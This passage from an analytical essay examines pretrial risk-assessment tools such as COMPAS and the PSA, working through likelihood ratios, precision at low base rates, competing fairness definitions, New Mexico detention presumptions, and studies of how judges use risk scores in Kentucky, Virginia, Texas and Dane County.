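Pollanen puts the ratio for current tools at between about 2 and 6. The paper's only direct estimate is for COMPAS and uses data on 4,743 defendants in Broward County. The tool's "high risk" label for violence covered 39.6% of the people police later arrested for a violent offence and 9.2% of the others, a ratio of 4.3 (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 5.8). The base rate in that dataset was 17.3%, partly because it used a broader definition of violence, and precision was 47%. At a 3% base rate, the same ratio would give a precision of 12%.

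Pollanen calls the number of flagged people a court must hold to prevent one violent offence the *number needed to detain*. It equals one divided by the precision. With a ratio of 4.3, it is between five and six at a 5% base rate, between eight and nine at 3%, and more than twelve at 2%. The measure assumes that jail prevents every offence the detainees would have committed, and it ignores how long they are held. If each detainee spends three months in jail awaiting trial, preventing one offence at a 3% base rate takes about two years of jail in total.

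Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the journalists who compiled the Broward data had mistakenly dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended. This left 998 too many reoffenders in the file on reoffending of all kinds. Removing them lowers the base rate from 45% to 36% and the precision from 61% to 52%. The likelihood ratio stays at 1.9, because it compares the share of reoffenders who were flagged with the share of non-reoffenders who were flagged, regardless of the relative sizes of the two groups. The file on violence has the same fault, so the 47% is probably too high, while the 4.3 and the projections from it may be about right.

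A tool's likelihood ratio also depends on the cut-off used to flag people. When Larson and colleagues counted both "medium" and "high" violence scores as flags, they found a ratio of 1.9. At a 3% base rate, precision would be under 6%, and about 18 people would be held for each offence prevented. In the invented population of 1,000, flagging groups C and D gives a ratio of 3.8, and flagging only group D gives 9.

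If the law required a precision of at least 30%, a flag with 12% precision could not justify detention by itself. A cap on detentions would limit only how many of the flagged people a court held.

### Recalibration and ranking

If a tool's probabilities are wrong, developers can *recalibrate* it by converting its scores so that predictions match observed rates. Suppose a tool gives its top-scoring defendants a 60% risk, but only 12% of them offend. After recalibration, it gives them a 12% risk. The ranking doesn't change, so the same people are at the top and the same share of them would offend.

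Pollanen proves this for any conversion that keeps scores in the same order. If *f* is the conversion, the people who score at least *t* on the old scale are exactly those who score at least *f*(*t*) on the new one, so *s*, *q* and their ratio don't change. Some methods merge neighbouring scores, which removes some cut-offs but cannot create a better one.

Recalibration can still change whom a court detains. If the law requires each detainee to have at least a 30% risk of violence, the uncorrected tool would recommend detaining everyone with the top score, and the corrected tool none of them. The proof also assumes that everyone's score is converted in the same way. A developer who recalibrates separately by neighbourhood can change how defendants rank, though only by adding information that the original score lacked.

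Studies of risk tools usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a tool scores a random offender above a random non-offender. Because each comparison takes one person from each group, the AUC is the same whether 3% or 50% of defendants offend. Pollanen cites a review by Sarah Desmarais, Kiersten Johnson and Jay Singh that found a median AUC of 0.68 for violent reoffending across 19 tools, and a Kentucky study that found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.66 for the PSA.

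A simple model shows what an AUC of 0.70 can mean. Suppose 3% of the people assessed are future offenders, and their scores and everyone else's follow bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give that AUC.

| Non-offenders flagged | Future offenders flagged | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46% | 2.3 | 7% |
| 5% | 18% | 3.7 | 10% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.4 | 23% |

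A stricter cut-off raises precision, but the tool then misses nearly everyone who would offend. In the last row, it flags about 12 people out of 10,000 and finds fewer than 3 of the 300 future offenders. To reach a ratio of 32, the cut-off would have to be so strict that the tool flagged about one future offender in 50,000. Real scores do not follow neat curves, and a tool with only six or ten levels has no cut-off that extreme. Most of Pollanen's range of 2 to 6 is inferred from ranking measures in this way, so it is less certain than the COMPAS estimate.

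### How heavier policing can lower precision

Heavy policing adds *markers*, such as pending charges and convictions, to the records of people who would never commit a violent offence. Pollanen's second main theorem concerns what this does to precision in two groups, one more heavily policed than the other. It assumes that:

- the same share of each group would offend;
- the tool counts yes-or-no markers and flags anyone who has enough of them;
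- the markers are independent of one another, both among people who would offend and among people who would not;
- future offenders have the markers equally often in both groups;
- people who would not offend have them more often in the heavily policed group.

Under these assumptions, the tool's likelihood ratio at any given cut-off is lower in the heavily policed group, and the best ratio it can achieve there is no higher than in the other group. The gap in false positive rates between the groups grows exponentially as the tool uses more markers, provided it flags people for having a large enough share of them.

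Suppose a tool uses three markers, each of which applies to 68% of future offenders, 15% of non-offenders in a lightly policed group, and 35% of non-offenders in a heavily policed group. If the tool flags anyone with at least two markers, it flags 76% of future offenders in both groups, but 6% of non-offenders in the lightly policed group and 28% in the heavily policed group. Each marker is 2.3 times as common among non-offenders in the heavily policed group, but those non-offenders are 4.6 times as likely to be flagged. If 3% of each group are future offenders, they make up 28% of the people flagged in the lightly policed group and 8% in the heavily policed group.

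Pollanen's own illustration keeps these marker rates but uses ten markers with a moderate correlation between them:

| | Lightly policed | Heavily policed |
|---|---|---|
| Future offenders flagged | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| Precision at a 3% base rate | 64% | 11% |
| Number needed to detain | 1.6 | 9.1 |

The sixfold gap in precision should not be taken as an estimate for real courts, because a ratio of 56.7 is about ten times what Pollanen attributes to the best current tools.

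The assumption about future offenders is also doubtful, since heavy policing presumably adds markers to their records too. Pollanen tests a version in which their marker rate rises from 68% to 75% in the heavily policed group, and the gap in precision narrows from sixfold to about fivefold. A larger increase could close the gap. Suppose heavy policing doubles every marker rate, from 30% to 60% among future offenders and from 15% to 30% among everyone else. In both groups, a tool that requires all three markers would then flag future offenders at eight times the rate of everyone else. It would find 22% of future offenders in the heavily policed group and 3% in the other. Heavier policing lowers attainable precision only if it makes future offenders' records harder to distinguish from everyone else's.

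The evidence from Broward County fits the theorem only in part. Black defendants there had 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants on average, and a false positive rate for violence 2.9 times as high, the kind of amplification Pollanen predicts. In the tables of Larson and colleagues, which use the looser cut-off, the likelihood ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 2.0 for white defendants. But precision was higher for Black defendants, at 21% compared with 17%, because more of them had a new violent arrest on record (14% compared with 9%). The lower likelihood ratio may not reflect policing, because the same cut-off flagged 41% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants, and ratios tend to fall as a tool flags a larger share of people.

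Results for the PSA in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, are also mixed. Severson and Ferguson's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* examined 22,387 felony cases and found that the violence flag performed poorly for Black defendants, while the scores for missed hearings and new arrests performed similarly across racial groups. If extra markers had generally weakened the tool's signal, one might expect those two scores to perform worse for Black defendants too.

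### Exceptions within the flagged group

Precision is an average, and a few people in a flagged group may be far more dangerous than the rest. If 100 flagged people include 10 with a 60% risk and 90 with a risk just under 7%, the group's precision is still 12%. Finding those 10 may still be possible, because the bound only determines how strong the evidence about them has to be.

A judge who starts from a flag with 12% precision needs further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 7.5 to reach 50%, and she may have it. A recent, credible threat would be enough if 30% of the flagged people who would offend had made one and only 4% of the other flagged people had. Pollanen notes that the bound applies to human judgement as well as to algorithms. The arithmetic does apply to both, but the range of 2 to 6 comes from tools that rely largely on criminal records, so it doesn't measure the value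 of a witness's testimony.

### What released defendants can show

The base rates and likelihood ratios come mostly from people whom judges released. If the people in jail are more dangerous, the true base rate is higher and the required likelihood ratio is lower. Pollanen calls this the strongest objection to the argument and acknowledges that a higher base rate lowers the required ratio, but then describes the analysis as "more conservative" for that reason. That description is wrong, because a higher base rate would mean that the published required ratio is too high, which would weaken the case against the tools.

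Pollanen's better reply is that the correction would have to be very large. Even if the base rate doubled from 3% to 6%, a tool would need a ratio of about 16 to reach 50% precision. The argument can be extended, because a tool with a ratio of 6 reaches that precision only when the base rate is about 14%. If a court releases 70% of defendants and they have a 3% risk, the other 30% would need an average risk of about 41% to bring the overall rate that high. It would be surprising if their average risk were that high, though some jailed defendants may well be that dangerous.

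Pollanen also cites Dobbie, Goldin and Yang's finding that releasing more defendants raised violent crime by only about half a percentage point. That estimate covers marginal defendants, whose release depended on which judge they got, and shows little about people whom nearly every judge would jail.

Missing outcomes can also distort the likelihood ratio, a problem Pollanen's reply does not address. Suppose a tool flags 100 people. Judges jail 40 of them, whose average risk is 40%, and release the other 60, whose average risk is 12%. If all 100 had been released, about 23 would have offended. But the tool's recorded precision will be only about 12%, because judges have already jailed the higher-risk people it flagged.

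Pollanen argues that if jailed defendants are much more dangerous than released ones, judges can already identify them without the algorithm, and that if they are not, violence is rare and most of the tool's flags are wrong. But judges may have relied partly on the algorithm to identify them. And if judges can pick out very dangerous people, they can predict rare violence well enough to detain, even if a tool adds nothing.

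The gap between arrests and offences may matter more than any of this. If police arrest only a quarter of the people who commit a violent felony on release, a 3% arrest rate implies a 12% offence rate, and the likelihood ratio needed for 50% precision falls from 32 to about 7.

### Whether better tools could reach the standard

The bound holds for every possible classifier, but it only relates three quantities and doesn't limit how high the likelihood ratio can go. Whether a future tool could reach a ratio of 32 is an empirical question. Pollanen thinks criminal records are unlikely to yield a tenfold improvement, because researchers have studied them so extensively. Virginia's experience in sentencing is consistent with this, since a more complex model with more information hardly improved on the state's simple score. New kinds of information might improve prediction more, but Pollanen opposes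 gathering more intrusive data for this purpose.

Some kinds of violence may be easier to predict. Richard Berk, Susan Sorenson and Geoffrey Barnes built a model to forecast new arrests for domestic abuse, and police rearrested 21% of the defendants it identified. That is well above the 12% projected for COMPAS, though the figures cover different offences and populations.

### Detaining people by charge or record

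Legislatures can also tell judges to presume that certain defendants are dangerous, without using a statistical tool, as Congress did for some federal charges. *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness?* (Moore, Ferguson and Guerin, 2023) points out that a law of the form "if this condition holds, then detain" is also an algorithm, and that researchers can test it as they would a statistical tool.

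Since a constitutional amendment in 2016, New Mexico judges may detain anyone accused of a felony if prosecutors prove by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would keep others safe. In 2021 and 2022, legislators proposed presumptions that would have shifted the burden to the defendant. The bills failed, so researchers could use the records of 15,134 felony defendants released between 2017 and 2021 in Bernalillo County, which includes Albuquerque, to check what happened to those each presumption would have covered.

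The table shows how many faced a new violent felony charge before their case ended. The likelihood ratios follow from the study's counts.

| Defendants covered | People | New violent felony charge | Likelihood ratio | People held per charge prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All released felony defendants | 15,134 | 455 (3.0%) | 1.0 | 33 |
| Accused of a first-degree felony | 136 | 4 (2.9%) | 1.0 | 34 |
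| Accused of a violent felony | 5,986 | 228 (3.8%) | 1.3 | 26 |
| Any earlier felony conviction | 5,687 | 210 (3.7%) | 1.2 | 27 |
| Two or more missed hearings in two years | 2,714 | 113 (4.2%) | 1.4 | 24 |
| Three or more earlier violent convictions | 970 | 46 (4.7%) | 1.6 | 21 |
| Top PSA score for new arrest, with violence flag | 453 | 30 (6.6%) | 2.3 | 15 |

Among these defendants, using a violent charge to predict who would face a new violent felony charge was little better than choosing at random. People accused of first-degree felonies, the most serious category, were no more likely than average to face a new violent felony charge, though there were only 136 of them. The broadest bill, House Bill 27, would have covered as many as 9,501 of the 15,134 defendants, of whom 3.7% faced such a charge. The PSA did better than any of the legislative rules, but it would still have required jailing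 about 15 people to prevent one violent felony charge. Moore and colleagues doubt that any rule built from these factors could reduce that number below 10.

The data suit this question well because they cover only people who were released. The bills would have added detentions to those that judges already ordered, and the study measures the danger posed by the people they might have added. It does not show how well a violent charge or a high PSA score would identify dangerous people among *all* defendants, since judges may already have jailed those with the strongest evidence against them. Moore and colleagues make this point about the PSA.

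They also assume that a presumption would detain everyone it covers. In practice, some defendants would rebut it, which would improve its accuracy if judges chose well whom to release. Prosecutors might also bring more serious charges to trigger it, which could make it less accurate.

Letting prosecutors choose would not have helped much either. Judges denied or dismissed motions to detain 1,411 of the defendants, and 61 of those (4.3%) were later charged with a new violent felony. The ratio is about 1.5, higher than for most of the presumptions but lower than for the PSA.

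A spokesperson for New Mexico's governor objected to the researchers' conclusions, saying that each new violent felony means a victim and a family who suffered. Detaining everyone accused of a violent felony would have prevented up to 228 new violent felony charges over the four years, about 3% of the county's violent felony cases. It would also have jailed 5,758 people who faced no new violent felony charge, including 5,137 who faced no new charge of any kind.

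## Equal treatment of groups as a further constraint

A court that may hold at most 200 of 1,000 defendants could take all 200 from one ethnic group and stay within its cap. A rule can also satisfy a penalty term, an error bound or an individual minimum while detaining mostly members of one group, because none of these depends on group membership. Researchers have therefore proposed equality between groups as a further constraint, but they disagree about what should be equal.

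### Three kinds of equality

Suppose the invented population consists of two ethnic groups, 500 Highlanders and 500 Lowlanders, and that more of the high-risk defendants are Highlanders:

| Group | Risk of a violent offence | Highlanders | Lowlanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 200 | 300 |
| B | 5% | 150 | 150 |
| C | 16% | 110 | 40 |
| D | 40% | 40 | 10 |

The base rate is 9.0% for Highlanders and 4.8% for Lowlanders. A court with a 10% threshold holds 150 Highlanders and 50 Lowlanders. Whether it treats the two equally depends on the definition:

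- *Calibration* requires that people with the same score offend at the same rate, whichever group they belong to. The scores here pass, because a score of 16% means a 16% risk for everyone.
- *Equal detention rates*, also called statistical or demographic parity, require the court to hold the same share of each group. It holds 30% of Highlanders and 10% of Lowlanders.
- *Equal false positive rates* require the court to hold the same share of those who would not offend. It holds 26% of such Highlanders and 8% of such Lowlanders.

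The court could satisfy either of the last two definitions and still hold 200 people:

| Rule | Highlanders held | Lowlanders held | Offences prevented | False positive rate (Highlanders, Lowlanders) | Precision (Highlanders, Lowlanders) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single 10% threshold | 150 | 50 | 44 | 26%, 8% | 22%, 21% |
| Equal detention rates | 100 | 100 | 38.5 | 16%, 18% | 26%, 13% |
| Equal false positive rates | 105 | 95 | 39 | 17%, 17% | 25%, 13% |

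To equalise detention rates, the court releases 50 Highlanders from group C and jails 50 Lowlanders from group B instead. Each swap adds 0.11 expected offences, or 5.5 in total. Equalising false positive rates takes about 45 swaps. Under either rule, a jailed Highlander would have been about twice as likely as a jailed Lowlander to offend if released.

### Why the definitions conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the conflict from the relationship between precision and the base rate. Solved for the false positive rate *q*, with π again the base rate and *s* the share of future offenders flagged, the earlier formula becomes

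q = [π ÷ (1 − π)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × s

Suppose a tool flags 60% of future offenders in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with a precision of 25% in both. If the first group has a base rate of 10%, the tool flags 60 of its 100 future offenders. At 25% precision, it must flag 240 people in all, including 180 of the 900 who would not offend, which is a false positive rate of 20%. If the second group has a base rate of 5%, the tool flags 90 of the 950 who would not offend, or 9.5%. A developer can equalise the two false positive rates only by changing the precision or the share of future offenders flagged in at least one group.

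Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a threshold. They ask for calibration in each group, the same average score in both groups for people who would offend, and the same average score in both groups for people who would not. Call these two averages *y* and *x*. In a calibrated tool, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

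(1 − π)x + πy = π

and therefore

x ÷ (1 − y) = π ÷ (1 − π)

The left side is the same for both groups, so the right side must be too, which requires equal base rates. The only exception is a tool that predicts perfectly, giving 0 to everyone who would not offend and 1 to everyone who would. The theorem holds for human judges as well as for algorithms. It also holds approximately, in that a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

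Equal base rates make it possible to meet the three conditions, but they don't guarantee that a useful tool will do so. Suppose two groups have a base rate of 8%. In one, everybody's risk is 8%. In the other, a tenth of the people have a risk of 35% and the rest have a risk of 5%. A court using a 10% threshold would release everyone in the first group and detain a tenth of the second. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make this point with simulated data, and conclude that differences in detention rates are poor evidence that a court is applying different standards.

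### The dispute over COMPAS

Larson and colleagues analysed the Broward County scores for ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation. They counted a medium or high recidivism score as a flag and a new arrest as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

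The journalists concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the right test was the third row, where the figures are nearly the same. Other defenders of the tool checked its calibration. Among people with a score of 7, for example, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants reoffended, according to Corbett-Davies and colleagues.

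ProPublica answered that the results look very different to defendants whom the tool wrongly classifies as future criminals. Precision measures how likely a flagged person is to be arrested again, which is what a judge wants to know. It doesn't measure how likely the tool is to flag someone who will not be arrested again, and that chance was nearly twice as high for Black defendants.

Both sides' figures were correct. The rearrest rate in these data was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so by Chouldechova's equation the two groups could not have both equal precision and equal error rates. Barenstein found a processing mistake that inflated the rearrest rates but hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates.

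Differences in criminal record explain part of the gap in false positives. Among people who were not rearrested, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the severity of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

If COMPAS had lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants while keeping precision at 59%, it would have missed about 70% of the Black defendants who were rearrested, up from 28%. Chouldechova suggests that it may be better to let precision differ, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group.

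Calibration is also too weak a test to rule out discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In both racial groups, 20% of defendants would reoffend. The official uses criminal records to give Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all a score of 20%. If the court jails everyone who scores above 30%, it jails some Black defendants and no white ones. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, so an auditor would have to look at how the official produced the scores to find the discrimination.

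### The price of equality in Broward County

The public safety a court gives up for equality depends on how risk is distributed in its population. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated this loss for 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County. They predicted arrest for a violent crime within two years using their own model, which left out race, rather than the COMPAS scores. Each rule had to detain 30% of defendants and prevent as much violent crime as its constraint allowed. They repeated this on 100 random splits of the data, choosing thresholds on 70% of the defendants and testing them on the rest.

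With a single threshold, the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people with no new violent arrest, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The table compares the constrained rules with the single-threshold rule.

| Constraint | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees whom the single threshold would release |
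|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of convictions | 4% | 10% |

Since the number of detainees is fixed, every lower-risk person in the last column takes the place of a higher-risk person whom the court releases. With about 1,000 detainees, equal detention rates would mean roughly 170 such exchanges.

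As derived earlier, a single threshold is the best rule without a fairness constraint. Adding a fairness constraint generally means that the best rule has a separate threshold for each race. If the court must hold 30% of each group, it prevents the most crime by holding the riskiest 30% of each, so the threshold is higher in the group with more high-risk people. Separate thresholds are also generally needed if the groups must have equal false positive rates. Suppose a court holds some low-risk members of a group while releasing riskier ones. If it releases 100 people with a 5% risk, it avoids 95 needless detentions and can jail 113 people with a 16% risk without changing the group's false positive rate. It then prevents 18 offences instead of 5. The court can keep making such exchanges until it holds only the riskiest members of each group, but the two groups' thresholds need not be equal.

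With separate thresholds, a court may release a Black defendant and jail a white defendant who poses the same risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect that American courts would subject such a rule to *strict scrutiny* under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. Under this standard, the most demanding in judicial review, the government must show that it needs the racial classification to achieve a compelling purpose. A constraint meant to produce racial equality could therefore be unlawful because it sets thresholds by race.

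The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that using race to decide which other facts an algorithm should consider is not necessarily unlawful. For example, if unstable housing predicts arrest for white defendants but not for Black defendants, a developer could use race to discover this and then count housing only for white defendants. Separate thresholds are harder to defend in this way, because they treat people differently even when the tool has estimated their risks correctly.

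A court can reduce the disparity without classifying anyone by race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest collecting better data, raising the threshold for everybody, or replacing jail with supervision. In the invented population, a 30% threshold would lower the false positive rate from 26% to 5% for Highlanders and from 8% to 1% for Lowlanders. The gap would shrink from 17 percentage points to 4, but the ratio of the Highlander rate to the Lowlander rate would rise from about three to about four.

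Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022) goes further, arguing that reformers should reduce the social inequalities that produce different base rates, and the harm that a high score causes, instead of choosing between definitions of fairness. If a high score led to a text message instead of detention, unequal false positive rates would matter much less. But a court that still detains some people has to choose between the definitions in those cases.

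### Whether the price is real

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, deny that society necessarily pays this price. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Courts want to know who will commit a violent offence, but the data record arrests.
2. Police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct, so arrests exaggerate any difference in offending.
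3. Studies that find a cost of fairness count a tool's mistakes by comparing its predictions with those arrests.
4. A fairness constraint shifts predictions in the opposite direction to the bias. If it does not shift them too far, it makes predictions of arrest worse without making predictions of offending worse.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that relying on arrests could make white defendants look safer than they are. But the evidence of police bias is much stronger for drug offences than for violence, and the estimated rises of 7% and 9% concern arrests for violent offences. In a particular county, the bias could run in either direction.

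Even if police are biased in the way the argument requires, the size of the bias matters. Equal detention rates in the invented population meant releasing Highlanders with a 16% risk and jailing Lowlanders with a 5% risk. If these are risks of arrest and no arrests are wrongful, the exchange avoids reducing safety only if police catch Highlanders who offend at least 3.2 times as often as Lowlanders who offend (16 ÷ 5). If police catch Highlanders who offend only twice as often, the released Highlanders are still 1.6 times as likely to offend as the jailed Lowlanders. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite an estimate that police are, on average, more than twice as likely to arrest a Black person as a white person for an offence. They accept that a constraint could correct too much or too little.

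In their own study, they first compared the COMPAS scores of Black people in Broward County with those of otherwise similar people, using three statistical methods for estimating causal effects. They report that being Black raised the score by 12% to 19%. They then trained a standard model on the data and found that it widened the gap. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score in the data and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions.

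Neither result measures bias in arrests. The article says the comparison controls for criminal history, but its list of variables includes no earlier arrests or convictions, so differences in criminal record could account for some of the 12% to 19%. The model was trained to reproduce COMPAS scores, not to predict arrests. Its wider gap shows that imitating a tool's output can exaggerate a disparity, but not that COMPAS exaggerated a disparity in the arrest data it was trained on.

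In the second part, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai required their model to give high-risk ratings at nearly the same rate to Black people and others. They checked the results for 1,244 people against a follow-up file, which showed that 441 were rearrested within two years.

| | Original model | Model with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| People rated high risk | 300 | 23 |
| Rated high risk but not rearrested | 90 | 3 |
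| Rated low risk but rearrested | 231 | 421 |

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai point out that mistaken high-risk ratings almost disappeared, and argue that the rise in mistaken low-risk ratings is not a real drawback, because rearrest is a biased measure. But the constrained model made so few mistaken high-risk ratings because it rated hardly anyone as high risk. A rule that released everybody would satisfy the constraint and make none. Corbett-Davies and colleagues held the number of detainees fixed, so their figures show the effect of requiring equality alone. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's figures also include the effect of a 92% cut in high-risk ratings. When they required equal error rates instead, the number of high-risk ratings also fell, from 431 to 219.

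The study therefore does not establish that fairness can be achieved without an increase in actual offending. Its follow-up data record rearrests, as the earlier studies' data did, so they do not show how many of the 421 people committed a violent offence or how many of the other 803 offended without being caught. The argument still succeeds as a warning that the rises of 7% and 9% are estimates of violent arrests. The true rise in violent offences could be smaller, zero or larger, depending on how police in Broward County treat people who commit the same crimes.

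Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also rely on research by Emily Black and colleagues, who argue that for almost any prediction task, several models are equally accurate and some of them produce smaller disparities. That is a good reason to make developers look for the ones with smaller disparities, but searching for them can't remove the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, which arises however a tool calculates its scores.

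### Equality by jailing more people

A court can also equalise false positive rates by treating the better-off group worse. With a single 10% threshold, it jails 26% of harmless Highlanders and 8% of harmless Lowlanders. If it detains the same Highlanders and adds 87 Lowlanders from group B, both rates are 26%. This satisfies the constraint, but no Highlander is better off. Needless detentions rise from 156 to 238, and the extra 87 detentions prevent only about 4 offences.

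An optimiser could arrive at this solution without anyone intending it. Suppose the objective subtracts 0.10 for each detention, and the optimiser must equalise false positive rates with no cap on the number of people held. Releasing about 94 Highlanders from group C would lower the objective by 0.06 each, or 5.6 in total. Jailing the 87 Lowlanders would lower it by 0.05 each, or 4.3 in total. Since jailing the Lowlanders lowers the objective less, the optimiser does that.

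A cap of 200 would prevent the total from rising, but the court would still jail Lowlanders with a 5% risk, as it did in the first example. Requiring an individual risk of at least 10% would prevent those detentions. The court could then equalise the rates only by releasing Highlanders, which would cut needless detentions from 156 to about 77 and raise missed offences from 25 to 40. The court would also release most of the 110 Highlanders in group C while jailing all 40 Lowlanders in the same group. Those Lowlanders could fairly object that they have the same risk as the released Highlanders, and that the court is holding them because of their ethnicity.

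## How judges and agencies use the scores

A cap, a minimum risk or a fairness constraint affects who is jailed only when an official acts on it. In a typical American court that uses a risk tool, staff calculate the defendant's scores, a table converts them into a recommendation, and a judge decides whether to follow it. The limit on detention is often written into the table, which officials can change without changing the statistical model.

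### The table between the score and the recommendation

For the PSA, this table is the Release Conditions Matrix, which older studies call the decision-making framework. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes the version used in Dane County, Wisconsin. It combined the three PSA scores with local policies and values, state law and the county's resources to produce a recommendation about bail and supervision, which judges could reject. Because the table depends partly on resources, two counties can give different recommendations for people with identical scores.

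Suppose a tool sorts the invented population of 1,000 into four levels that match groups A to D, and 40% of each group face a violent charge. A county committee writes the first set of recommendations below. After police arrest a released man for a shooting, the committee adds a rule that moves anyone with a violent charge up one level.

| Group | Risk | Original recommendation | New recommendation if the charge is violent |
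|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | Release | Release with reminders |
| B | 5% | Release with reminders | Supervision |
| C | 16% | Supervision | Detention |
| D | 40% | Detention | Detention |

The original table recommends detention for the 50 people in group D. The amended table adds 60 people from group C, whose detention would prevent about 10 offences. The committee has lowered the detention threshold for defendants with a violent charge from above 16% to below it. But the tool's weights, ranking and calibration have not changed, so a study of how well the scores predict arrests would not detect the lower threshold.

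Fixed tables are also hard to improve from ordinary records. As Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai (2025) explain in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, the rules that produce pretrial recommendations are deterministic, so everyone with the same inputs gets the same recommendation. A county that always recommends detention for group D has no record of how judges treat that group when the table recommends supervision.

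### The power to depart

A judge who must consider each defendant individually has to be able to reject the recommendation. But even rare rejections can undo a limit written into the table.

Under the amended table, the county recommends detention for 110 people and some form of release for 890. Suppose judges release 20% of the first group and detain 10% of the second. They then hold 177 people, 88 from the first group and 89 from the second. The judges have followed about nine in ten recommendations but hold about 60% more people than the county recommended detaining.

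A legislature could let judges release someone despite a recommendation to detain, but not the reverse. In the example, the court would then hold 88 people. The table would actually limit detention, but judges would have to release a few defendants they have good reason to fear, such as someone with a short record who has just made a credible threat. A statute could let prosecutors prove such a threat separately.

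### Kentucky, Virginia and Texas

A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. It presumed release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but judges could depart from that presumption if they gave a reason. Megan Stevenson studied the law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using data on more than a million criminal cases. Judges substantially changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants who left jail before trial rose only slightly, and the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and pretrial crime also rose, and racial disparities in detention did not change once Stevenson allowed for differing regional trends.

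Kentucky introduced the law everywhere at once, so Stevenson had to compare outcomes before and after it, and something else could have changed at the same time. The fading effect is still hard to explain if judges were responding to the scores themselves, because judges kept receiving the scores.

A 2015 Virginia study by Mona Danner, Marie VanNostrand and Lisa Spruance had more encouraging results. It evaluated the Praxis, a table that uses a defendant's risk level and type of charge to recommend release or detention and a level of supervision. In pretrial agencies that used the Praxis, officers were 2.3 times as likely to recommend release at the first appearance as in agencies that did not, and judges were 1.9 times as likely to grant it. Judges received the Praxis recommendations through officers who already advised them, which may have made it more influential than a score sheet. But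 the study assigned the Praxis to whole agencies, so differences between local courts could account for some of the gap. Release at the first appearance also doesn't measure total time in jail, since a defendant detained that day may be released the next.

*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) compares people booked just before and just after Travis County, Texas, adopted a risk score. Release without money bail increased and detention fell. The sudden change makes the comparison fairly convincing, but the county changed both its release policy and the information judges received, so the study measures their combined effect.

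Combined reforms are even harder to interpret. The Center for Justice Innovation's *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026) reports on efforts to reduce jail use in New Orleans and in Lucas County, Ohio, where a risk tool was used alongside other measures, including programmes that send people to treatment instead of jail. A fall in the jail population there cannot be credited to the tool alone.

### The Dane County trial

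The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School ran a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At a first appearance there, a court commissioner chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail. The commissioner and the lawyers on both sides saw the PSA scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings, and nobody saw them in the other half. Researchers then followed the cases for two years.

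Danser and colleagues report that the recommendations moved decisions modestly in the direction they pointed. The effect was clear for people with a score of 5 out of 6 for a new arrest:

| Decision for people with a score of 5 | With the PSA | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

For this group, the PSA made decisions harsher. Across all cases, it had no detectable effect on days in jail, missed hearings, new crime, new violent crime or measures of racial fairness. People committed new crimes before their case ended in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without.

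Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. The first is that the PSA ranked people poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high and low scores for failure to appear missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The second is that bail rarely changes behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another.

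That estimate would make the tool's benefits very hard to see. For every 1,000 people with a score of 5, the PSA moved about 130 from a signature bond to cash bail. If 5% of those 130 behaved better as a result, the county would avoid misconduct by six or seven people, far too few for a trial of this kind to detect. The lack of any change in jail days is also less surprising given that most of the extra cash bail was $500 or less, which many people could presumably pay.

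### Whether the judge or the table was more accurate

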